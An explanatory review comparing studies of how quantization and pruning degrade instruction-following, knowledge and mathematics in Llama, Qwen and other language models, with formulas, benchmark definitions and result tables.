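# Loss of instruction-following in compressed and pruned language models

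## How models are compressed and how instruction-following is measured

A compressed language model can keep most of its performance on perplexity and knowledge tests but stop following instructions. For example, it may answer multiple-choice biology questions correctly but, when asked for three bullet points on photosynthesis, write an essay or repeat one sentence over and over.

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* that instruction-following is the first ability to collapse as a model loses parts. Martra (2025) argues nearly the reverse in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*. Judging between them requires some knowledge of what compression does to a model and what the tests measure.

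### From base model to instruct model

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given the prompt "List three causes of the First World War", such a model may list three causes, or it may just as easily write another exam question, since exam papers contain one question after another.

Developers make an instruct model by training a base model further. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts with target answers, and often add a stage that rewards answers people prefer or a program can verify. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, separates the user's turn from the model's reply. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) credits this kind of instruction tuning with recent improvements in instruction-following. The extra training normally adjusts the base model's existing weights and adds no new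 component, so there is no separate instruction-following module that a compression method could leave unchanged.

### Quantization

Compression makes a trained model smaller or reduces the computing resources needed to run it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, pruning removes weights or larger parts of the model, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers often follow compression with healing, a short training run meant to restore lost abilities.

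Reducing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 16 bits to 4 cuts its memory use from about 16 GiB to about 5.7 GiB (Han and Qu, 2026, *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*). The reduction is 2.8-fold rather than fourfold, mostly because 4-bit versions usually keep the tables that convert between tokens and internal vectors at 16 bits.

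Simple quantization is rounding. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it as

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum runs over a group of weights, commonly 128 of them. Suppose $N=4$ and the largest weight in the group is 0.8. The step $\Delta$ is then 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. Nearly everything survives, only more coarsely. In the common 4-bit setting the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for each input, stay at 16 bits.

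The popular 4-bit methods prioritize reducing different rounding errors. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) uses approximate information about the curvature of the error to compensate for rounding. AWQ finds the channels of a weight matrix that meet large activations, multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding, and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the relative error. The NF4 format, which *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) uses, needs no sample text, and its levels suit weights that follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

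### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the model's matrices. Magnitude pruning, the simplest version, removes the weights closest to zero. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* notes that the matrices keep their shape, so the model runs no faster without special software for sparse matrices. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that some GPUs can use to run faster. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "structured sparsity", although it removes individual weights rather than whole structures.

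Structured pruning proper removes entire units and leaves a smaller dense model. *TriSP* (2026) notes that such a model benefits directly from standard GPU software. Structured pruning has two main forms.

Width pruning narrows the layers by removing attention heads (the units that move information between token positions) or neurons in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. In Llama models, the MLP neurons are paired across two matrices, and one matrix produces gate values that scale the output of the other. Martra explains that a neuron must therefore be removed from both matrices together.

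Depth pruning deletes whole layers. One common method, which *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) uses, first removes the layers with the lowest Block Influence, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. A layer scores near zero if it barely changes the direction of its input.

Pruning ratios, the fractions removed, are hard to compare across papers because they can be calculated from different totals. Martra's 40% setting for Llama-3.2-1B refers to MLP neurons. It cuts the MLP width from 8,192 neurons to 4,916 and leaves attention unchanged, which removes about 322 million weights, or roughly 26% of the model. Dhoka and colleagues delete two of the same model's sixteen layers and report 12.5%, the fraction of layers removed.

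### Calibration data and the Taylor score

Most pruning methods choose which weights to remove by running a small amount of text, called calibration data, through the model. SparseGPT, a standard unstructured method, looks for a sparse matrix whose output on that text is as close as possible to the original matrix's. Wanda, which is usually compared with SparseGPT, uses the text to estimate how large the activations are and scores each weight accordingly.

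Pruning methods that rely on calibration text use very little of it. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all, and name C4 (text scraped from the web) and Wikipedia as the common defaults. In *LLM-Pruner*, Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) use only ten passages of 128 tokens from a collection of books. A weight that has little effect on such text looks expendable, regardless of what it does when the prompt contains an instruction. Magnitude pruning avoids this problem by using no text, but it also takes no account of what the weights do.

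The importance score in Ma and colleagues, which Salim and colleagues also adopt, comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, that is, a straight-line approximation. For a weight $w$ it is

$$I(w)=\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|,$$

the absolute value of gradient times weight. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of the calibration text. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight moves. Setting the weight to zero moves it by $-w$, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight disappeared.

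If one weight is 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 and another is 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3, their Taylor scores are 0.01 and 0.03. Pruning by Taylor score would therefore remove the larger weight first, while magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one first.

The scores are approximated because exact ones would require evaluating the network once for every removed parameter, as Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) observe in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. A single backward pass, which training already uses, gives all the gradients the approximation needs. Their version squares the product instead of taking its absolute value. For structured pruning, Salim and colleagues add up the scores of all weights in an attention head or MLP neuron, rank these groups within each layer, and remove the lowest-scoring ones.

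The gradient should be close to zero at the end of training, which would make every score close to zero too. Ma and colleagues argue that this holds only for the original training data, and their calibration text is not drawn from it.

The approximation has weaknesses. It extrapolates linearly from $w$ all the way to zero, and it scores weights one at a time, so two heads that duplicate each other can both look dispensable. Most relevant here, it measures how much each weight matters for predicting the calibration text, so if that text is a novel, weights that help predict novels score higher. Martra instead ranks each neuron by the difference between its largest and smallest incoming weights, which requires no text or gradient.

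### Three ways of scoring a model

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the LM Evaluation Harness, the testing software that Salim and colleagues, Martra, and Ning and colleagues use. The harness takes three kinds of measurement, which place very different demands on a damaged model.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$ it is

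$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives the true next token a probability of one tenth every time, its perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity is better. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from its own output, so the test can't detect whether one wrong word would lead the model to make further errors.

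Likelihood-scored multiple choice doesn't require the model to generate text. The software computes the probability of each answer option after the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. For a question $x$ and an option $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the score is $\log P(a\mid x)=\sum_j \log P(a_j\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$. Longer options tend to score lower because they add more negative terms, so evaluators often divide by length. Evaluations on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, usually compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D, which is simpler.

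This method always selects one of the given options, so a model cannot give a malformed answer. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend it for weak models and base models, because it can rank models that cannot yet write a good answer. For the same reason, a high score is poor evidence that anyone could use the model. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still scores its multiple-choice tasks this way.

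In free-generation tests, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a typical example in which the program must find the final number in the answer. Ning and colleagues compare a strict match, which takes only the number after a fixed answer marker, with a flexible match, which searches for numbers anywhere in the text. A model that correctly works out 72 but omits the marker fails the strict match, so this format failure gets the same score as an arithmetic error. Biderman and colleagues warn that readers can hardly tell the two apart without the model's outputs or the details of the extraction code.

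A paper that compares results on MMLU and an instruction-following benchmark varies both the ability being tested and whether the model must generate text to show it.

### IFEval

Most of the studies measure instruction-following with IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). IFEval uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, so it doesn't need human graders or a second model as judge.

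| Kind of constraint | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | exactly N bullet points; all output in JSON |
| Keywords | 4 | use a given word N times |
| Length | 4 | stay under a word limit |
| Letter case | 3 | write only in lower case |
| Content | 2 | add a postscript |
| Combination | 2 | repeat the request, then answer it |
| Start and end | 2 | finish with a given phrase |
| Language | 1 | reply only in a given language |
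| Punctuation | 1 | use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark's 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request. They used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Strict scoring runs the checker on the response as it stands, which can be unfair. For example, if the prompt requires a particular closing phrase and the model prints it in bold, the extra asterisks break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the response and counts a success if any of them passes. These are the original and every combination of removing the asterisks, dropping the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is") and dropping the last. Loose scoring also produces some false passes, since dropping a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

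Either way of checking yields two accuracies. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the model meets, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it meets all of them. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently, it passes a prompt with two constraints $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the time and one with three about 51% of the time. Real failures are not independent, because a response that becomes repetitive tends to fail several constraints together, but prompt-level accuracy cannot exceed the pass rate of the hardest constraint in the prompt.

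An "IFEval score" can therefore be any of four numbers. Dhoka and colleagues report strict prompt-level accuracy, Salim and colleagues describe theirs as instruction-level, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. None of the four measures the quality of the answer. A cover letter without commas passes the comma check even if it is gibberish, and a broken model meets some constraints by accident. Newer benchmarks such as IFBench and ComplexBench use more varied and complex constraints, though *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most tests of this type still focus on English.

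Two of the pruning studies also use *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 10,000 real-world schemas that specify which fields a piece of JSON data must contain and what type each must be. Geng and colleagues built it to test software that forces a model's output into a valid form, but the pruning studies use it to measure how often a compressed model produces valid JSON.

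### Retention

To compare losses across tests, researchers divide the compressed model's score by the original model's. Ning and colleagues and Dhoka and colleagues both call this ratio retention:

$$R=\frac{\text{compressed score}}{\text{original score}}.$$

A retention of 1 means no loss, and a value above 1 means that the compressed model scored higher. Retention also depends on which IFEval accuracy is used. If compression lowers the pass rate per constraint from 80% to 60%, instruction-level retention is 0.75. On prompts with two independent constraints, the same drop lowers prompt-level accuracy from 64% to 36%, a retention of 0.56.

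Guessing causes a different distortion. On a four-option test a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25%, so its retention cannot fall anywhere near zero. Dhoka and colleagues therefore also report chance-corrected retention:

$$R_c=\frac{\text{compressed score}-\text{chance}}{\text{original score}-\text{chance}}.$$

They set chance at 0.25 for MMLU and at 0 for IFEval.

If compression lowers a model's MMLU score from 0.65 to 0.45 and its IFEval score from 0.70 to 0.42, raw retention is 0.69 for knowledge and 0.60 for instruction-following, so instruction-following seems to have suffered more. Correcting for MMLU's chance score of 0.25 reverses the order, because knowledge retention drops to $0.20/0.40=0.50$ while IFEval retention stays at 0.60. The correction becomes unreliable when the original model scored close to chance. With an original MMLU score of 0.30, the denominator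 is only 0.05, so a change of 0.02 in the compressed model's score moves the corrected retention by 0.40.

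## Pruning experiments that track which ability falls first

Salim and colleagues, Dhoka and colleagues and Martra each pruned several models and compared the losses across different kinds of test. Only Salim and colleagues conclude that instruction-following goes first. Their main evidence is the damage curve of one 8B model under one pruning method, and in their results for a 3B model, mathematics usually falls earlier and further. Mathematics also collapses in the four smaller models that Dhoka and colleagues tested, while instruction-following holds up better. Martra's base models even gained on IFEval, but their initial scores were so low that the gain is weak evidence of better instruction-following.

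### One 8B model at ratios from 10% to 70%

Salim and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at ratios from 10% to 70%. At each ratio, they removed the attention heads and MLP neurons with the lowest Taylor scores, all in one step, and then tested the model on three groups of tasks. The instruction-following group consists of IFEval and JSONSchemaBench. The knowledge and reasoning group has nine question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The language-modeling group measures perplexity on two bodies of text and includes BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

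Instruction-following fell fastest. At 30% pruning, the IFEval score had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41, or 55% of its original value, and the model had largely stopped producing JSON that matched the requested schema. Knowledge and reasoning declined roughly linearly, with more than half of the original accuracy left at 50% pruning. Language modeling declined last, so Salim and colleagues warn against judging a compressed model by perplexity.

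The curve leaves out mathematics because GSM8K belongs to none of the three groups. It can therefore show that instruction-following falls before question-answering and language modeling, but not that it falls before every other ability. The groups are also tested differently. Both instruction-following benchmarks require the model to write an answer, while the harness scores the other two groups from probabilities. Guessing also raises the question-answering scores, for instance on WinoGrande, one of the nine benchmarks, where each question has only two options.

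Salim and colleagues do not name the calibration text they used for this curve. The omission matters because their results for the smaller model depend heavily on that text.

### Repetitive answers and wrong answers

Salim and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct at ratios from 10% to 50% with three calibration texts: BookCorpus, which contains text from thousands of free books, the training problems of GSM8K, and a mixture of both. They then went through the saved answers to distinguish fluent mistakes from complete breakdowns.

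Repetitive text compresses well, so their program flags an answer as degenerate if zlib, a file-compression program, can shrink it to less than 30% of its original size. It also flags any answer in which one three-word sequence makes up more than half of the text. Each GSM8K item then counts as correct, wrong but coherent, or degenerate.

The unpruned model gave degenerate answers to 0.3% of GSM8K problems. At 50% pruning, the share was 27% overall, ranging from 10% with GSM8K problems as calibration text to 51% with BookCorpus. On IFEval, the calibration text made little difference, and the degenerate share rose to between 50% and 70% with all three texts. Some of those are false positives, because the program flags text that compresses well, including lists and JSON. It also flags 9.2% of the unpruned model's IFEval answers.

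Salim and colleagues argue that much of the measured loss in mathematics is really a failure to respond coherently, and that the collapse in instruction-following hardly depends on the pruning data.

The results only partly support the point about mathematics. At 50% pruning, 30% of the GSM8K failures were degenerate answers, so about 70% were coherent by the program's standard but wrong. A repetitive answer also doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. In an example from Salim and colleagues, the unpruned model correctly works out that a man is 32. The pruned model writes a long string of added threes, incorrectly gives the total as 9, and repeats the whole line. It still finishes with the required answer marker, followed by the number 9.

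Neither source of pruning data contains varied instructions. BookCorpus is prose and GSM8K is word problems, so no calibration text would raise the Taylor score of a weight that matters mainly for following instructions such as obeying a word limit or writing valid JSON. The three IFEval curves may overlap because none of the three calibration texts exercises that ability. Calibrating on chat prompts would have been a more informative comparison, but Salim and colleagues used such data only in the training after pruning.

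In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give further evidence against attributing lost mathematical ability to incoherent text. They removed one layer at a time from three instruct models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured task accuracy and repetition. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely intact when they removed layers near those whose removal hurt mathematics and code most. In Mistral, removing layer 24 sharply increased repetition with no matching drop in accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer before it began repeating itself.

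Shrestha and colleagues then tested arithmetic without asking for a long answer. They gave the models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the probability of the answer's first token. In Llama, accuracy on these prompts fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle. Problems with format or with coherence over a long answer cannot explain this drop, so it shows that pruning can damage the arithmetic itself. The result does not transfer directly to the experiments of Salim and colleagues, who removed heads and neurons rather than layers.

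### Mathematics falls first in most of the 3B results

The complete results for the 3B model fit Salim and colleagues' headline finding poorly. After 10% pruning with BookCorpus as calibration text, GSM8K fell from 0.723 to 0.187, while IFEval fell only from 0.764 to 0.702. These GSM8K scores use the flexible match, so missing answer markers are not the cause. When they estimated the Taylor scores from a distillation loss instead of the ordinary prediction loss, GSM8K was hardly better, at 0.220.

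Dividing the pruned scores by those of the unpruned model (0.723 on GSM8K, 0.545 for the average of MMLU and ARC, and 0.764 on IFEval) gives these retentions:

| Calibration text | Pruning ratio | GSM8K | MMLU and ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems | 10% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K problems | 30% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K problems | 50% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| BookCorpus | 10% | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
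| BookCorpus | 30% | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| BookCorpus | 50% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Mixture | 10% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Mixture | 30% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Mixture | 50% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Salim and colleagues report fifteen such settings, including those at 20% and 40% pruning, for models pruned without further training. IFEval has the lowest retention in two of them, by less than 0.02 each time, and both used GSM8K problems as calibration text. Up to 30% pruning, IFEval and the knowledge average decline at nearly the same rate. At 50%, IFEval drops well below the knowledge average, but by then the knowledge scores are between 0.28 and 0.30, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-option questions.

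Mathematics scores vary the most in this table, and the variation comes from the calibration text. At 30% pruning, GSM8K accuracy is 0.506 after calibration on GSM8K problems and 0.042 after calibration on books, whereas IFEval stays between 0.532 and 0.546. The order in which this model loses abilities therefore depends as much on the calibration text as on the abilities themselves.

Other work on calibration partly supports this reading. *Think Before You Prune* (2025), a paper on self-reflective pruning of reasoning models, reports that calibrating on general web text causes large GSM8K losses under every pruning method tested. Calibrating on GSM8K preserves accuracy at 20% sparsity, and the benefit is largest for methods that use gradients, such as the Taylor score. A different paper with the same main title, *Think Before You Prune* (2025), on calibration with a model's own solutions,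 found a much smaller effect: after calibration on pre-training text, its pruned reasoning model still reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a drop of only 3.3%. Evidently, calibrating on book or web text doesn't severely damage mathematical ability in every model or under every method.

In Salim and colleagues' experiments, 30% pruning leaves the 8B model with 55% of its IFEval score and the 3B model with about 70%. This is surprising because a larger model would normally be expected to have more capacity to spare. Part of the gap may come from scoring. The 3B figures average all four IFEval accuracies, while the paper describes IFEval only as a measure of instruction-level adherence. NVIDIA's model page lists four-way averages of 0.774 for the unpruned 3B model and 0.804 for the unpruned 8B model. The 3B model's starting average of 0.764 is close to NVIDIA's figure, but the 8B model's starting score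 of 0.74 is clearly below it. The 8B score looks more like a prompt-level accuracy, which falls faster for the same damage.

### Four small models without some of their layers

Dhoka and colleagues did include mathematics. They studied small models that people use as agents, which have to call tools, return valid JSON and refuse unsafe requests. They removed whole layers, chosen by Block Influence. Their four instruct models have between 1.2 and 1.7 billion parameters and come from four developers, so the results do not depend on one model family.

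They tested six abilities on each model:

- JSON output, on 150 schemas from JSONSchemaBench.
- Function calling, which requires the right function name with the right arguments.
- Instruction-following, on 300 IFEval prompts.
- Mathematics, on 200 GSM8K problems.
- Safety, on 100 unsafe prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones that it should answer.
- Knowledge, on 300 MMLU questions.

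All prompts were zero-shot, meaning that they contained no worked examples, and all used the model's own chat template.

The number of layers removed differs between the models because Dhoka and colleagues wanted damage that was severe but still measurable, and removing four of Llama's sixteen layers had pushed five of the six abilities down to chance level. Retention levels are therefore not comparable across models, but the order of the abilities within each model is. The table gives chance-corrected retention after the main cut, with the mean rank in the bottom row (1 is the most damaged).

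| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Mathematics | JSON output | Knowledge | Safety | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
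| Mean rank | | 1.62 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Function calling and mathematics keep at most 7% of their original score in every model. Instruction-following keeps between 20% and 66%, and on average it is the most robust of the six abilities.

That last position depends on the correction for guessing. In raw retention, IFEval ranks fourth from the bottom in all four models, behind knowledge (0.57 to 0.87) and safety (0.75 to 0.85). Subtracting the chance scores lowers both of those abilities. It also reduces agreement between the four models' rankings, as measured by Kendall's W, from 0.92 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1. Dhoka and colleagues therefore claim only that function calling and mathematics are among the most damaged abilities in every model, and that the order of the rest depends on the model. With test sets of this size, the uncertainty is about ±0.1 per ability, so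 the difference between the mean ranks of IFEval and safety means very little.

Removing fewer layers produces the same pattern. Qwen loses function calling (0.00) and nearly all mathematics (0.01) when four of its 28 layers are removed. Llama with one layer removed keeps at least 0.75 of every ability except mathematics, which falls to 0.35.

Dhoka and colleagues computed Block Influence on 126 answers written by the unpruned models, drawn equally from six pools that included mathematics, function calls and prompts with checkable constraints. Mathematics still collapsed, and unlike in the 3B model, the calibration text cannot explain why. However, Block Influence uses text more crudely than the Taylor score, because it does not measure whether a layer helps to produce the right answer.

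Many of the function-calling failures are format failures. After the main cut, Llama produced a parseable call for 6% of the function-calling prompts and Qwen for none. On the JSON prompts, Llama produced parseable JSON 10% of the time and Qwen 16%. Salim and colleagues count JSON output as instruction-following, and in all four models it declines more than IFEval performance, usually much more. If Dhoka and colleagues had grouped JSON output with IFEval, instruction-following would have looked considerably more fragile and the two studies would have disagreed less, though mathematics would still have been near the bottom.

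Pruning also weakens refusal, another behavior that instruct models learn after pretraining. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

### The rise in Martra's base models

Martra removed only MLP neurons and worked mainly with base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, at seven pruning levels from 0% to 60%. Knowledge and mathematics scores fell as expected. In the 3B model, removing 10% of the neurons lowered MMLU from 0.561 to 0.433 and GSM8K from 0.268 to 0.142. IFEval rose from 0.094 to 0.131 in the same 3B model, and from 0.104 to 0.152 in the 1B model at 40%. Martra therefore refers to "robust instruction-following" in the title.

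The relative gains, 46% for the 1B model and 39% for the 3B, look large because the starting scores are tiny. Martra's IFEval scores for base models all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 541, so they are prompt-level accuracies. The 1B model went from 56 passed prompts to 82. Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring settings, from 77 prompts at 10% pruning to 69 at 20% and 98 at 30%.

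Martra suggests that removing neurons acts as regularization, clearing away spurious patterns that the model memorized in training. The results at 60% pruning make this hard to accept as the full explanation. The 1B model's perplexity rises from 12 to 323 on Wikipedia text, and from 6 to 2,941 on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Yet it still passes 74 IFEval prompts, more than the unpruned model. A model this damaged has not become better at understanding instructions. More likely, its damaged output satisfies different constraints by accident. Settling this would require reading the answers that passed.

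Martra makes a similar argument about TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Scores on one version rose steadily with pruning, while scores on a version that counts only picking the single correct answer stayed flat. Martra concludes that pruning had flattened the model's probabilities, which happened to raise scores under the first version's scoring rule. The same caution seems warranted for IFEval in base models.

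An appendix repeats the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and there the rise disappears:

| Neurons removed | MMLU, base | MMLU, instruct | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruct | IFEval, base | IFEval, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.311 | 0.456 | 0.066 | 0.339 | 0.104 | 0.364 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.261 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| 60% | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

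The instruct model loses 22.7 points on IFEval at 60% pruning, but it has already lost 21.8 of them at 40%. Its scores fall to the level of the pruned base model. Martra's explanation is that pruning removed what instruction tuning had added.

The title's claim does not hold for instruct models, because pruning can remove instruction-following only from a model that has learned it. The base model never had, and the 56 prompts it passed are mostly what one would expect from ordinary text continuation. The instruct model had learned the skill and passed about 197 prompts, but it lost that advantage when pruned. Martra states that the pattern in the base models does not replicate in the instruct model. The appendix is therefore a better guide than the title to how a deployed assistant will behave after compression.

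The appendix does not show which ability fell first, however, because it reports the instruct model only at 0%, 40% and 60% pruning. At 40%, knowledge scores are already at chance and mathematics scores are close to zero, so only tests between 0% and 40% could show the order.

IFEval retention may also overstate how much instruction-following survives pruning. Dhoka and colleagues set the chance score for IFEval at 0, but Martra's base models pass between 9% and 18% of the prompts without any instruction tuning. Dhoka and colleagues' figures imply that pruned Llama passes about 19% of its prompts and pruned SmolLM2 about 15%, so these two models may pass few prompts beyond those they would pass by accident. Pruned OLMo passes about 40%, which is clearly more. The comparison is rough because the prompts and templates differ between the studies, but it weakens the case that instruction-following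 is the most robust ability in small models.

### Reasons for the different orders

The studies differ in so many respects at once that no single cause can account for the disagreement. Some candidates fare better than others.

| | Salim and colleagues | Dhoka and colleagues | Martra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8B and 3B instruct | four instruct, 1.2–1.7B | 1B and 3B base, 1B instruct |
| Removed | attention heads and MLP neurons | whole layers | MLP neurons |
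| Selection | Taylor score | Block Influence | range of incoming weights |
| Prompts | chat template, otherwise harness defaults | chat template, no examples | harness defaults, five examples for MMLU and GSM8K |
| Most damaged | instruction-following (8B), usually mathematics (3B) | function calling and mathematics | mathematics and knowledge (base) |

There is little evidence that small models lose mathematics first and larger ones lose instruction-following first. The 8B curve doesn't include mathematics, and Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layers from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, cut its GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%. A 7B Qwen model fell from 89.4% to 2.1% on the same test. They did not run IFEval, so their results don't show which ability falls first, but they do show that mathematics can collapse as completely at 8B as at 1B. IFEval retention also varies more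 than threefold among the four models Dhoka and colleagues tested, which are all about the same size.

Removing a layer deletes a whole step of the computation, which plausibly hurts tasks that need many steps. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on one 8B instruct model in *From LLMs to LRMs*. They retrained every pruned version on the model's original instruction-tuning data, so their scores reflect both the damage from pruning and the recovery from retraining. At a pruning ratio of 40%, the model lost 56% of its average score on five generation tasks with layer removal and 42% with width pruning.

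On IFEval alone, the choice of method within each category mattered more than the category. The unpruned model scored 74.1. At 40% pruning, four ways of selecting layers gave scores from 27.9 to 50.1, and two width-pruning methods gave 36.4 and 57.3. The lower width-pruning score came from LLM-Pruner, the gradient-based method that Salim and colleagues adopted. Their 8B curve may therefore show a larger loss of instruction-following than some other methods would cause.

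Ding and colleagues also report PopQA, a factual recall test in which the model has to write the answer without options to choose from. At both 20% and 40% pruning, five of the six methods kept a larger share of the IFEval score than of the PopQA score. SliceGPT, the better of the two width-pruning methods, kept 86% of the IFEval score and 37% of the PopQA score at 20%. Retraining on instruction data presumably helped IFEval more than recall, but knowledge still looks more fragile than instruction-following in this 8B instruct model when both tests require a written answer.

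Martra compared four ways of ranking neurons by their weights alone. At 10% pruning of the 1B base model, the method Martra chose raised perplexity on the last-word test from 5 to 18, while the other three raised it to between 407 and 1,523. Martra therefore limits the findings to this criterion. Together with the effect of the calibration text in Salim and colleagues' 3B model, this suggests that how units are selected affects the order in which abilities decline at least as much as the kind of unit does.

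The unpruned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scores 0.45 on IFEval in the study by Dhoka and colleagues and 0.364 in Martra's, while NVIDIA's page lists 59.5 out of 100. NVIDIA's figure is higher because it averages all four IFEval accuracies, whereas the other two are strict prompt-level accuracies. Those two studies also prompted the model differently. Dhoka and colleagues used a subset of the prompts and the model's chat template, while Martra kept the harness defaults. Salim and colleagues mention having to switch the chat template on, so Martra's model probably received its prompts without the markers it was trained on.

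Worked examples in the prompt have a large effect on the knowledge score. Martra measured 0.456 on MMLU for this model with five examples, while Dhoka and colleagues measured 0.32 with none. Their score is only 0.07 above chance, which leaves almost no room to observe a loss of knowledge. Their knowledge ranking for Llama is therefore nearly meaningless, and they concede as much for both Llama and OLMo. The mathematics score does not depend on prompt style in the same way. It fell to 0.017 in Martra's instruct model despite five worked examples, and Dhoka and colleagues measured a retention of 0.07 in their zero-shot tests.

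Some evidence suggests that abilities fail in a consistent order, which would make these design differences less important, but this has not been shown for the abilities at issue here. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight instruct models in seven ways and found that tasks with short answers failed in nearly the same order under most types of damage. They also tested four tasks with long answers, including instruction-following, function calling and multi-step reasoning, on four of the models. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

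## Surveys of quantized, pruned and distilled models

Surveys test many compressed models on the same benchmarks, which helps distinguish general patterns from effects specific to one model or method. Their results differ between quantization and pruning.

Instruct models with 7 billion or more parameters rarely lose much of their instruction-following ability when quantized to 4 bits. The loss is visible at 4 bits in some models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and at about 3 bits in an 8B model. Removing half the weights causes a visible loss in 7B and 8B models and usually a smaller one in larger models. Whether this pruning reduces instruction-following more than knowledge depends on the model and on which knowledge tests the researchers average.

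### An 8B model from 8 bits to 3

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compares 13 quantization formats of the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checkpoint. The formats come from llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Each IFEval score is the average of the benchmark's four accuracies, and the perplexities are measured on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The number in each format's name is the nominal bit width, and S, M and L stand for small, medium and large variants.

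| Format | Size reduction | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 78.9 | 63.5 | 77.6 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 78.8 | 63.4 | 77.5 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 59% | 77.6 | 63.2 | 78.2 | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 64% | 78.7 | 62.8 | 78.5 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 79.1 | 62.4 | 77.4 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_L | 73% | 79.1 | 62.3 | 74.1 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 77.2 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 7.96 |
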